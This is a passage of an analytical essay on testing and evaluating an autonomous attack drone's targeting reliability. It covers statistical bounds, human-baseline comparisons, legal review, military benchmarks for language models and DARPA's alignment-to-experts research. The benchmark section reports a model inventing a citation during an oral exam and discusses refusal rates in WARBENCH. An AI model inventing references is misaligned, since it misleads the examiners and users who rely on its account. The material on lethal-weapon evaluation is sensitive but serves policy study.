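The drone's requirement is lenient by the standards of civil aviation. Software that keeps an airliner in the air must usually have a failure probability of about one in a billion. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can confirm a figure that low.

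A system that just meets a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would give them only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they are found, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate from the trend. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000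 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Versions do not fail independently, however. If they did, and each failed once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams get the same ones wrong. Two target recognisers trained on similar photographs would probably mistake the same camouflaged tractor for a tank. To show that shared failures were rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

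Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up proving by experiment that a system meets it, and they like neither choice. Their argument is sound for the failure rates they discuss, but the drone's requirement is much less strict. At five decisions an hour, it allows 0.005 failures per hour, which they would class as low reliability, so testing could in principle confirm that the drone meets it. The drone is short of trials by a factor of 50, which is a problem of money and range time, whereas the airliner is short by a factor of many thousands.

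### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using a Bayesian method, which also gives the probability that the system will keep working, as confidence levels do not. The method represents what people believe about the unknown failure rate, and how strongly they believe it, then updates those beliefs as results come in.

They assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, so the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). They also need a prior, which describes how plausible each value of λ seemed before the test. To represent ignorance, they use a flat prior, in which every rate from zero upwards is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes's theorem turns this into a distribution with density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that distribution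 gives t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

An autopilot that has flown 200 hours without failure therefore has even odds of flying another 200 without failing. It would have to fly a billion hours without failure before it had even odds of flying another billion.

The result depends on the prior, and a flat prior isn't really neutral, since it gives absurdly high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic". They therefore ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that would support this conclusion already gave the system a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

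The drone makes separate decisions, so its version of the calculation uses a flat prior on p between 0 and 1. After 60 clean trials, the chance that the next m decisions are also clean is 61/(61 + m). That chance is 50 per cent for the next 61 decisions and below 6 per cent for the next 1,000. A drone exactly at the required limit would have a 37 per cent chance of 1,000 clean decisions. Experience with similar systems could justify a more favourable prior, if that experience applies to this one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that an assessor need not specify the whole prior, but can state only the part that the evidence supports and then calculate the worst result consistent with it.

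### Driverless cars

The best-known civilian version of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and treat each mile as a trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

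That assumes a perfect record. If the cars' fatality rate were 20 per cent below that of human drivers, showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. This calculation also requires an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the improvement. Showing whether a machine meets a standard takes more evidence the closer its performance is to that standard.

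Claims about more common events require far less driving. By the same zero-failure method, 3.9 million miles would be enough for a claim about reported injuries and 1.6 million for one about reported crashes. A larger fleet also shortens the test. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could in six weeks drive the distance needed for a claim about deaths, and expects widespread deployment to be "the true test".

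Ten years later, this is roughly what has happened. Quartz (2026) reports that robotaxis run by the American company Waymo had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but a claim about deaths alone would need more miles. The evidence from single cities is weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found significantly fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles, but a typical human driver would have been in only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even a record with no such crashes would be weak evidence, because a human driver would have about a 30 per cent chance of achieving the same.

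Waymo built up these miles in service, among people who had not volunteered for a test. An armed force could collect evidence about the drone in the same way, but it would first have to use the drone in the operations for which it wanted the evidence.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 2,995 trials holds only if the trials are independent, their conditions match real use, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers recognise every failure. EDF Energy (2024), which runs British nuclear power stations, includes most of these in its conditions for statistical testing. It requires tests drawn at random from the operational profile, meaning the kinds of situation the system will meet and how often each will occur.

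Range trials are seldom fully independent. The agency might hold its 60 trials over six days, ten a day, using the same vehicles in the same light for all of a day's trials. If the light alone decided whether the drone was fooled, all ten trials in a day would have the same result. The agency would in effect have six trials, and having no failures would show only that the failure probability was below 39 per cent.

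Partial dependence between trials also affects the bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with one extra number, the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. When trials are independent, this number equals the ordinary failure probability. If the extra number is one half for the drone, the upper bound after 60 trials without a failure rises from 4.9 to about 8.8 per cent. If it is 1, the 60 trials provide no more evidence than a single trial.

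Salako and Zhao also find that a long clean run can eventually reduce confidence. They imagine an assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that failures cluster, and who interprets that doubt as pessimistically as possible. As clean results accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run would also be expected if the tests were too easy or the scoring was faulty. This is a worst case, and the effect disappears if the assessor can rule out clustering. It is probably a greater concern for thousands of simulated runs than for 60 live trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same researchers, describes situations in which a clean run gives less confidence than a run with some failures.

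Running more trials does not correct the error caused by unrealistic test conditions. Suppose that a fifth of the drone's real decisions will involve vehicles half hidden by trees, that it gets one in ten of those wrong, and that the test range has no trees. Its failure probability in use is then at least 2 per cent, 20 times the limit, even if it passes 10,000 trials there. Testers may not know which conditions matter. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

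Any change to the system restarts the count of trials, unless somebody can show that the change doesn't matter. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, insist on this even when the change is a repair. Running a program for 10,000 hours without failure is much better evidence than running it for 10,000 hours and fixing ten faults on the way, although neither program has a known fault at the end. If the drone's developers retrain its recogniser after 30 trials and then run 30 more, only the later 30 count for the version that units will receive, and the upper bound rises to 9.5 per cent. The developers could argue that the earlier trials are still relevant evidence, but that is hard to defend for a retrained model.

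Unrecognised failures inflate the score. If the scorers notice only half of the wrongful decisions, the upper bound after 60 apparently clean trials is 9.7 per cent, and the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 doubles to about 6,000. One failure can also hide another, as Ladkin points out. Suppose the drone decides to attack a tractor, but a jammed release mechanism keeps the weapon on board. The scorers might record a mechanical fault and never learn about the wrongful decision. To avoid this, they have to check the drone's internal log after every trial, even those that seemed to go well.

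Daniels and Tudor raise a more basic objection, that software does not fail at random. Given exactly the same circumstances, a faulty program fails every time. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Butler and Finelli accept that software is either right or wrong for a given input, but reply that the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures still occur as if at random. This reply works fairly well for the drone, since no two views of a vehicle are quite the same. The leap-year program is an example of unrealistic test conditions, because the test period left out a date that was certain to come, just as a month of trials in June would leave out snow.

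### Where modest reliability is enough

One objection is that armed forces rarely need one-in-a-billion reliability. Soldiers already rely on equipment that jams, misses or breaks down, and a weapon that fails one time in 20 may still be worth having. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Armed forces have to trade the sophisticated technology they need for protection from the enemy against the simple, conservative designs they need for protection from the system's own faults.

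The objection is right about many tasks, and the zero-failure formula shows which ones.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

With 60 trials, testing alone can support a claim of 1 in 20 but nothing much stricter. Accepting less confidence does not help much. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components. Even at that level, 60 clean trials would put the drone's upper bound at 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times its limit.

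A bound of 1 in 20 would be enough for a scouting drone whose reports an analyst checks, or for a supply drone that occasionally drops its load in the wrong field. A similar bound may also be enough for the attack drone's other requirement, on missed targets. If 40 of the 60 trials present a real enemy tank and the drone attacks all 40, its chance of missing one is below about 7 per cent. A commander who can send a second drone might accept that.

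A system usually has to be considerably better than its requirement to have a good chance of passing. If a service required 2,995 trials without a failure, a drone that makes one wrongful decision in 5,000 would have only a 55 per cent chance of passing. Allowing one failure in about 4,740 trials would raise that chance to about 75 per cent, but would require some 1,750 more trials.

Stricter claims are feasible where trials are cheap. For the computerised protection system of the UK EPR, a nuclear reactor planned for Britain, EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the real equipment and suggested looking into 50,000 on a simulator. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still expected 50,000 tests. If the system passed all of them, the results would support a failure probability slightly below 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence. These tests only require feeding signals to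 a computer, whereas testing a military system may require flying a drone or destroying a vehicle. The limit on what testing can show therefore varies from one system to another. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit that they never proposed. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the automatic scoring can be trusted.

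Still, 60 live trials are too few to show that the drone meets its limit on wrongful attacks, and relaxing the limit to suit the trials would allow more of these attacks. If a fleet of these drones makes 10,000 decisions in a campaign, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows about ten wrongful attacks on average. Sixty trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure probability of 4.9 per cent, which would result in about 490 wrongful attacks on average.

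## Which benchmark is good enough

Even with a precise measurement of the drone's error rate, the service needs a benchmark, a standard for judging whether that rate is good enough. It chose one wrongful decision in 1,000, but it could have required the drone to match the weapon it replaces, a trained gunner, or whatever else a commander could use that day. Armed forces have not agreed on any of these benchmarks. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, quote a US national security commission's finding that government agencies "lack common metrics to assess trustworthiness".

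### A fixed limit or the old weapon

With a fixed limit, the manufacturer and the testers know in advance what counts as failure. To apply the limit, testers need to know the probability of failure per demand across the situations the drone will meet, but 60 trials are too few to establish a probability as low as 0.001. Someone also has to justify the chosen limit. According to Browne and Bailey, whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

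The service could derive a fixed limit from the harm it is willing to accept, such as ten wrongful attacks in a campaign of 10,000 decisions. But it would still have to justify the figure of ten, and the natural defence is that present weapons do worse. A fixed limit therefore tends to depend on a comparison, even if unstated.

Under a single limit, a wrongful drone attack on an empty tractor also counts the same as one on a full ambulance. The service could set a separate limit of one in 10,000 for ambulances, but testers would then need about 30,000 trials without a failure to confirm it.

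If the service compares the drone with the anti-tank missile it replaces, the fair comparison is with the missile and its gunner together, because the missile makes no choices itself. Units can count the missiles they fire, but they probably haven't counted the times a gunner looked at a tractor and rightly held fire. Without that count, nobody can calculate an error rate per decision. Even with it, matching the old weapon would be little evidence that the drone is good enough if the old weapon was bad. Some new systems also have no predecessor. A drone that searches an area for hours without contact with its crew does a job that no missile team could do.

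### The human baseline

Another common proposal is that a machine is good enough once it does better than a trained person at the same task. The best-known military argument for this comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin does not expect autonomous weapons to behave perfectly, but is convinced that they "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". He concludes only that the research is worth pursuing. To turn his argument into a standard for fielding, a service has to add the last of these five steps:

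1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. They do so largely because of fear, anger, revenge and the need to protect themselves, which a machine need not share.
3. A machine can recognise targets and apply the law at least as well as a soldier.
4. It will therefore commit fewer violations than soldiers would in comparable circumstances.
5. A weapon that commits fewer violations than soldiers is good enough to field.

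Arkin bases his claim that soldiers often break the law mainly on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent reported hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These answers are disturbing, but they are self-reports and attitudes. The survey counts a soldier who kicked one civilian the same as one who did it every week, and it does not measure the number of wrongful attacks per decision to attack. Other figures on behaviour in combat are less reliable. Arkin also cites S. L. A. Marshall's finding that only 15 per cent of American soldiers interviewed after Second World War engagements had fired at enemy positions, but historians have since questioned whether Marshall collected the data systematically.

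Arkin's case is strongest on fear and anger. A gunner who thinks the vehicle ahead may be a tank has to consider that it may shoot first, whereas a drone can risk being destroyed while it waits for a better look. Arkin also attributes the American warship USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He is right that machines need not be vulnerable to this, but whether they are depends on how people build them. If developers train a recogniser mostly on scenes full of enemy tanks, it will tend to label doubtful vehicles as tanks.

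The claim about recognising targets is weaker, and Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the problems still to solve. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguishes the difficulty of getting machines to perceive objects from that of getting them to understand context. A camera may show a rifle clearly without showing whether the man holding it is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Armoured vehicles are easier to identify than people, and Sparrow endorses the suggestion that autonomous weapons be confined to narrow settings. The drone's marked area is an attempt to do this, but it depends on the crew drawing the area well.

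Nobody can confirm that the machine commits fewer violations without measuring both sides. Suppose gunners get 2 per cent of their attack decisions wrong and the drone 1 per cent. Testers want no more than a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real one. The number of trials for each side is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

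where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The sum in square brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the test needs about 2,300 trials of the drone and another 2,300 of the gunners. If the true rates were ten times lower, 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it would need about 23,500 on each side. With only 60 trials each, the gunners would have to make at least six wrongful decisions before a clean run by the drone counted as significantly better.

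Showing the drone's software and the gunners the same recorded scenes is much cheaper. It can also reduce the number of scenes needed, to about 800 in the best case, where the drone goes wrong only in scenes that also fool the gunners. But gunners watching recordings are not frightened, exhausted or angry. Arkin's argument depends on these weaknesses, so the test probably makes soldiers look better than they are in combat. It may also make the drone look better than it is, for example if the recordings contain no jamming.

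### What an average error rate leaves out

Even if the service somehow established that the drone's error rate was half that of its gunners, the drone might still not be good enough.

Every copy of the drone carries the same software, so its mistakes can repeat across the fleet. If 100 gunners each make one decision on the same morning, with a 1 per cent chance of error, on average one of them attacks wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more wrongful attacks is below one in ten million. But 100 drones with the same average error rate could all go wrong in the same kind of dust, which occurs on one morning in 100. All 100 would then attack the wrong vehicle on that morning, and none would on the other 99.

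Real drones and real gunners would both fall somewhere between these extremes. Arkin's list of reasons for war crimes includes weak leadership, unclear orders and the desire for revenge after heavy losses, each of which can affect a whole unit at once. Developers can also correct a shared fault in every drone with one update, although the updated drone then has to be tested again. The service could partly address this problem by limiting the harm on the worst day as well as the average, for instance by launching only a few drones at a time in new conditions.

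Drones and human gunners also make different kinds of errors. The drone will never attack out of revenge, but it might attack an ambulance whose red cross any gunner would have noticed. Browne and Bailey observe that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. This difference matters because civilians can take some care to avoid errors that they can foresee. They know to keep away from soldiers who have just lost friends, but they can't know which arrangement of hay bales a neural network will mistake for a tank. The argument that only the total matters still has force, because the victims are dead whatever caused the mistake.

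Responsibility is a separate difficulty. If a gunner deliberately shoots at an ambulance, a court martial can try him. If the drone shoots at one, the crew may have drawn the area correctly, the official may have followed the rules, and the developers may never have seen a similar picture. Arkin lists unclear responsibility among the unsolved problems. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander who orders the launch is responsible for it, as with artillery. That works when the commander knew, or should have known, that the drone was likely to go wrong in those conditions, but less well when nobody could have foreseen the error. Lowering the error rate makes mistakes less frequent but doesn't settle who must answer for them.

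An error rate per decision also does not measure how many decisions are made. According to Ethik und Militär (2014), Arkin acknowledges the objection that robots could make it easier to enter a war. If the drone's error rate per decision is half that of gunners, but commanders use it for three times as many decisions, wrongful attacks rise by 50 per cent.

Sparrow's deeper objection is that using machines to kill may be wrong in itself, however accurate they are. He thinks the theoretical basis for this view is weaker than some critics have claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. Someone who accepts his conclusion would reject such machines at any error rate.

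A service therefore has good reason to reject a drone that does worse than its gunners under the same conditions. If the drone does better, that counts in its favour, but the service still has to consider how its errors cluster, whom they hurt and who is accountable for them.

### The best alternative and the mission

By the standard of the best available alternative, the drone is good enough if its likely results are better than those of anything else the commander could do, including nothing. A commander under attack might have to choose between the drone tonight, artillery fire at map coordinates tonight, or a piloted aircraft tomorrow. The standard compares the drone with those options rather than with an ideal gunner.

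This reasoning is influential in the Pentagon. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo telling commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Delay can be dangerous, since soldiers may die while testers wait for more data. But whether it is the greater danger varies from case to case, and the memo gives one answer in advance for the whole department. For the drone, somebody has to estimate the civilian deaths, friendly losses and missed targets under each option. When the system is new, one side of the comparison is guesswork, and the option of waiting is easy to leave out.

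Another standard is how much the system contributes to the mission. The think tank Center for a New American Security warns in *Safe and Effective* (2025) that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its operational performance. For example, a more accurate recognition system won't help a brigade if its drones arrive too late. The obvious way to measure the contribution is an uplift study, in which people perform the same task with and without the AI.

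Uplift studies on a military scale are expensive, and small ones provide little evidence. If units with the drone stop an armoured column in six exercises out of ten, and units without it in four out of ten, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time even if the drone made no difference. Early exercises may also underestimate a new system because nobody has worked out the best tactics for it. Testers also have to count wrongful attacks in the results, because otherwise a drone that attacks indiscriminately could score well by destroying more of everything.

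### Legal compliance

Besides proportionality, the most important rules for the drone in the law of armed conflict are distinction and precautions. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to reduce harm to civilians, such as rechecking the target or choosing another time.

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also have to review new weapons before using them. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances" (reproduced in full in Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*). The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

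Such a review cannot replace the service's limit of one in 1,000, because the law does not set an acceptable error rate. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a tractor for a tank has not necessarily broken the law, so an attack that the service counts as wrongful is not always unlawful. Conversely, the drone might correctly identify an enemy tank but cause unlawful harm to the hospital next door when it destroys the tank.

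Reviewers still need to know how often the drone misidentifies vehicles in each setting, which is not yet known for a new system. When they review a rifle, they can assume that the bullet goes roughly where the soldier points it, and concentrate on what it does to the body. The commander later needs the drone's error rates too, because proportionality depends on the harm that the attacker expects, and a commander who has no idea how often the drone goes wrong near villages cannot sensibly estimate that harm.

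Roberson and colleagues add that reviews typically happen late in acquisition, when the design is hard to change. They describe an attempt to start earlier with Athena AI, an Australian system that looks for signs of surrender, protected symbols, noncombatants and injured people, and warns the operator not to attack them. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers worked through difficult scenarios and wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. This is a good way to turn law into features that testers can check. But the article was written by people involved in the project and reports no error rates, so it is better evidence of how the system was designed than of how accurately it works.

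### Scores on benchmark tests

Developers usually compare language models using benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. These tests cost little to run on a model that has never been used in combat. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* that commercial tests miss what matters in war.

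Jensen and Atalan point out that popular tests use fixed questions with clean data and clear answers, whereas commanders face incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive them. SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems, benefits from having a price for each solved problem, but nobody can price a military plan in the same way because it has to balance risk to the force, risk to the mission, the law and political aims. They would judge a model as an army judges a junior staff officer, by whether it understands the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity.

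Their simple keyword search of a large archive of research papers found that studies of benchmark tests for language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. These counts are rough, and the pair are promoting their own proposed Defense Benchmarking Suite, with tests for different military tasks. But their complaint about fixed questions is sound, and some of the new military tests have the same weakness.

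*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on three American sources: the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The tested models' average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, compared with about 33 for guessing among the three options. One question concerns an officer's financial disclosure form. Another describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and offer a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The question does not test whether a model can determine if 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the part that a commander needs help with.

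*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply legal rules. Nine models had to propose a course of action in each of 136 anonymised scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Military law experts wrote checklists, and three language models used them to score the answers. Legal compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The most common violations were disproportionate force (38 per cent of the total) and attacks on protected sites (27 per cent).

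Compression made the small models much worse. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on modest hardware. After this compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell to 7.5 per cent. A model's score in a data centre may therefore be a poor guide to how the version that fits inside a vehicle will perform. A high refusal rate did not indicate good legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but had a lower compliance score.

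The three models that did the scoring were also among the nine being scored, which is a weakness even with expert checklists. The scenarios deliberately contain legal dilemmas, so 92 per cent compliance does not mean that 8 per cent of a model's ordinary advice would be unlawful. Even a perfect result on 136 independent scenarios would only put the failure probability below about 2.2 per cent.

The US Army War College tried a test that lets examiners ask follow-up questions. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, report that three faculty panels gave four commercial models the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. All four passed. Claude averaged an A, while ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini averaged a B+. The conversations exposed faults that fixed questions might have missed. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum,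 and after 10 to 15 minutes Gemini's answers became repetitive and its voice became garbled.

The eight examiners knew they were talking to machines, and each model's 13 to 16 scores came from only three panels, so the statistical comparison is less secure than it looks from the number of scores. Using a human examination is also a problem. An officer who passes has usually spent two decades commanding people, so the college can take much of the officer's judgment for granted. A model can give the same answers without that experience. Boyce and colleagues accept that their test does not replicate the judgment and reasoning that officers need.

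The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmark tests a formal part of the Pentagon's test and evaluation. This makes sense for screening, because a model whose answers permit bombing hospitals should be ruled out before any exercise. But none of these three studies compares models' scores with their performance in real staff work, so there is no basis yet for a pass mark.

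### Decisions without a right answer

Some decisions have no agreed answer to score an AI against. Two competent, experienced commanders may disagree about whether striking a tank beside a farmhouse is worth the risk to the family inside. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called In the Moment that tries to evaluate AI in such cases by comparing it with people whom others trust.

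The idea comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the edge of a tumour, so researchers compare the computer's outlines with the range of outlines experts have drawn. If the computer's outlines regularly fall within that range, they consider it comparable to a human expert. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) set out a plan to do the same for battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

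Triage is a suitable subject because trained people often disagree about it. In a civilian study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, an emergency physician and a physician assistant made the same decision in only 28 of 50 cases. Requiring a machine to match human triage decisions would be meaningless without specifying whose decisions it must match.

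Researchers on the programme describe each person by a few attributes that affect difficult choices. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six, including fairness, risk aversion and a tendency to stick to protocol. They wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the options in each as high or low on an attribute. They told each language model which attribute to favour and counted how often it chose the matching option. Without instructions, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched about half the time. With instructions and a weighted vote over repeated answers, it matched 83 per cent of the high targets and 86 per cent of the low ones. The score measures how well a model can imitate a given set of priorities, whether or not they are good.

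The later evaluation tested whether people prefer a machine that shares their priorities. DARPA hired the contractor CACI to design and run it (DARPA, 2023). *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military participants, most of them combat medics. The team measured four attributes: how far each participant favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured members of their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants then saw decisions by AI systems, some close to their own priorities and some far from them, and rated how much they trusted each system.

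Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation. The result for delegation was stronger. Participants who were willing to delegate chose an aligned system over an unadjusted baseline 85 per cent of the time. The British government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a similar trial in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI.

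It is easy to read too much into the 85 per cent target because Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes it in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* defines it as how often people prefer an aligned system to a baseline, while *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The second is a much bigger claim, because a medic who prefers one machine to another might still prefer a colleague to both.

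The programme also measures trust rather than trustworthiness. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. People can be willing to delegate to a system that shares their faults. A medic who favours his own unit may well trust a machine that does the same, even though the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that sensible delegation depends on a system's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. For example, a machine with a medic's exact priorities is still dangerous if it cannot identify which casualties are bleeding to death.

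This method could help judge the drone's choice about the tank beside the farmhouse. The service could show the same scenes to a group of respected commanders and their legal advisers, and check whether the drone's choices fell within the range of theirs. It would be the wrong method for ambulances, where there is a right answer and the drone's choices should match it.

### One drone, several verdicts

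Suppose the service knew that the drone made exactly four wrongful decisions in 1,000. With invented but plausible figures for everything else, whether the drone passed would still depend on the standard used.

| Standard | What the service compares the drone with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 1 wrongful decision in 1,000 | Fails |
| Weapon it replaces | Missile teams in combat, 10 in 1,000 | Passes |
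| Trained human | Rested gunners with a clear picture, 3 in 1,000 | Fails |
| Best alternative tonight | Artillery fire that would kill more civilians | Passes |
| Best alternative tomorrow | Piloted aircraft, 2 in 1,000 | Fails, if the brigade can wait |
| Contribution to the mission | Brigades without the drone, which stop fewer armoured columns | Passes |
| Legal compliance | The law, for use on empty steppe | Could pass |
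| Legal compliance | The law, for use near a hospital | Fails, because it ignores people nearby |
| Public benchmark test | Other recognisers' scores on stored photographs | No agreed pass mark |
| Trusted commanders | The range of their choices in disputed cases | Passes, if its choices fall within the range |

The missile teams and the rested gunners could be the same people on different days. A manufacturer would prefer a comparison with tired gunners, and an opponent of the drone would prefer one with rested gunners, so the service should settle the conditions before anyone sees the results.

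Averaging these verdicts also makes little sense. The law comes first, because destroying more tanks does not excuse an unlawful attack. A limit on wrongful attacks comes next, and it should be no looser than the rate for gunners doing the same job in the same conditions. If a drone meets both requirements, its contribution to the mission and the available alternatives help decide whether it is worth having. A limit of one in 1,000 may be stricter than the gunners' own rate, but the service could still defend it by arguing that the drone's errors may come all at once.

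The service doesn't yet know the gunners' rate. It could start measuring it while the drone is still in development, by recording what gunners do in exercises, including each time they hold fire.

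## Whether tests resemble the first real use

A rate of wrongful attacks measured on a test range or in an exercise applies to a war only to the extent that the war presents similar situations. Testers call a test representative when it resembles real use, but the term means little until someone specifies which use and in what respects the test must resemble it.

### The operational profile

The operational profile, the list of situations a system will meet in use with the frequency of each, makes the idea precise. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of the drone's decisions, and the drone decides wrongly in that situation with probability fᵢ, its failure probability per decision is

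p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

A test is representative of a given use if testers draw its trials at random, in proportion to how often each situation occurs in that use. They can instead choose their own mix, for instance to try more of the rare cases, and then weight the failure rate in each situation by its true share of use. Either way, they need to know the shares. The software version and the crews must also match real use, and crews may behave differently when they know they are in a trial.

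Before first use, nobody knows what share of the drone's missions will take place under each set of conditions. The service may not know which country it will fight in, at what time of year or against whom. Records from older weapons help a little, but commanders sent missile teams where they thought those teams would be useful, and a drone that can search for hours will go to other places. The mix of conditions also depends on the drone itself, because crews will learn what it does well and use it for that, and its route determines which vehicles it sees.

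A strict requirement needs an accurate profile, because rare situations can decide whether the system meets it. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 involves an ambulance whose red cross is hidden under mud, and that the drone attacks every such ambulance. Those attacks alone would reach the limit. Sixty trials drawn perfectly from the profile would still have a 94 per cent chance of including no such ambulance, and planners who guessed the profile could easily leave it out.

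The service can at least write down its guess about how the drone will be used, and then vary that guess. If the drone would meet the requirement under every profile of use that informed people find plausible, it matters less which profile is right.

### Changing conditions and adapting enemies

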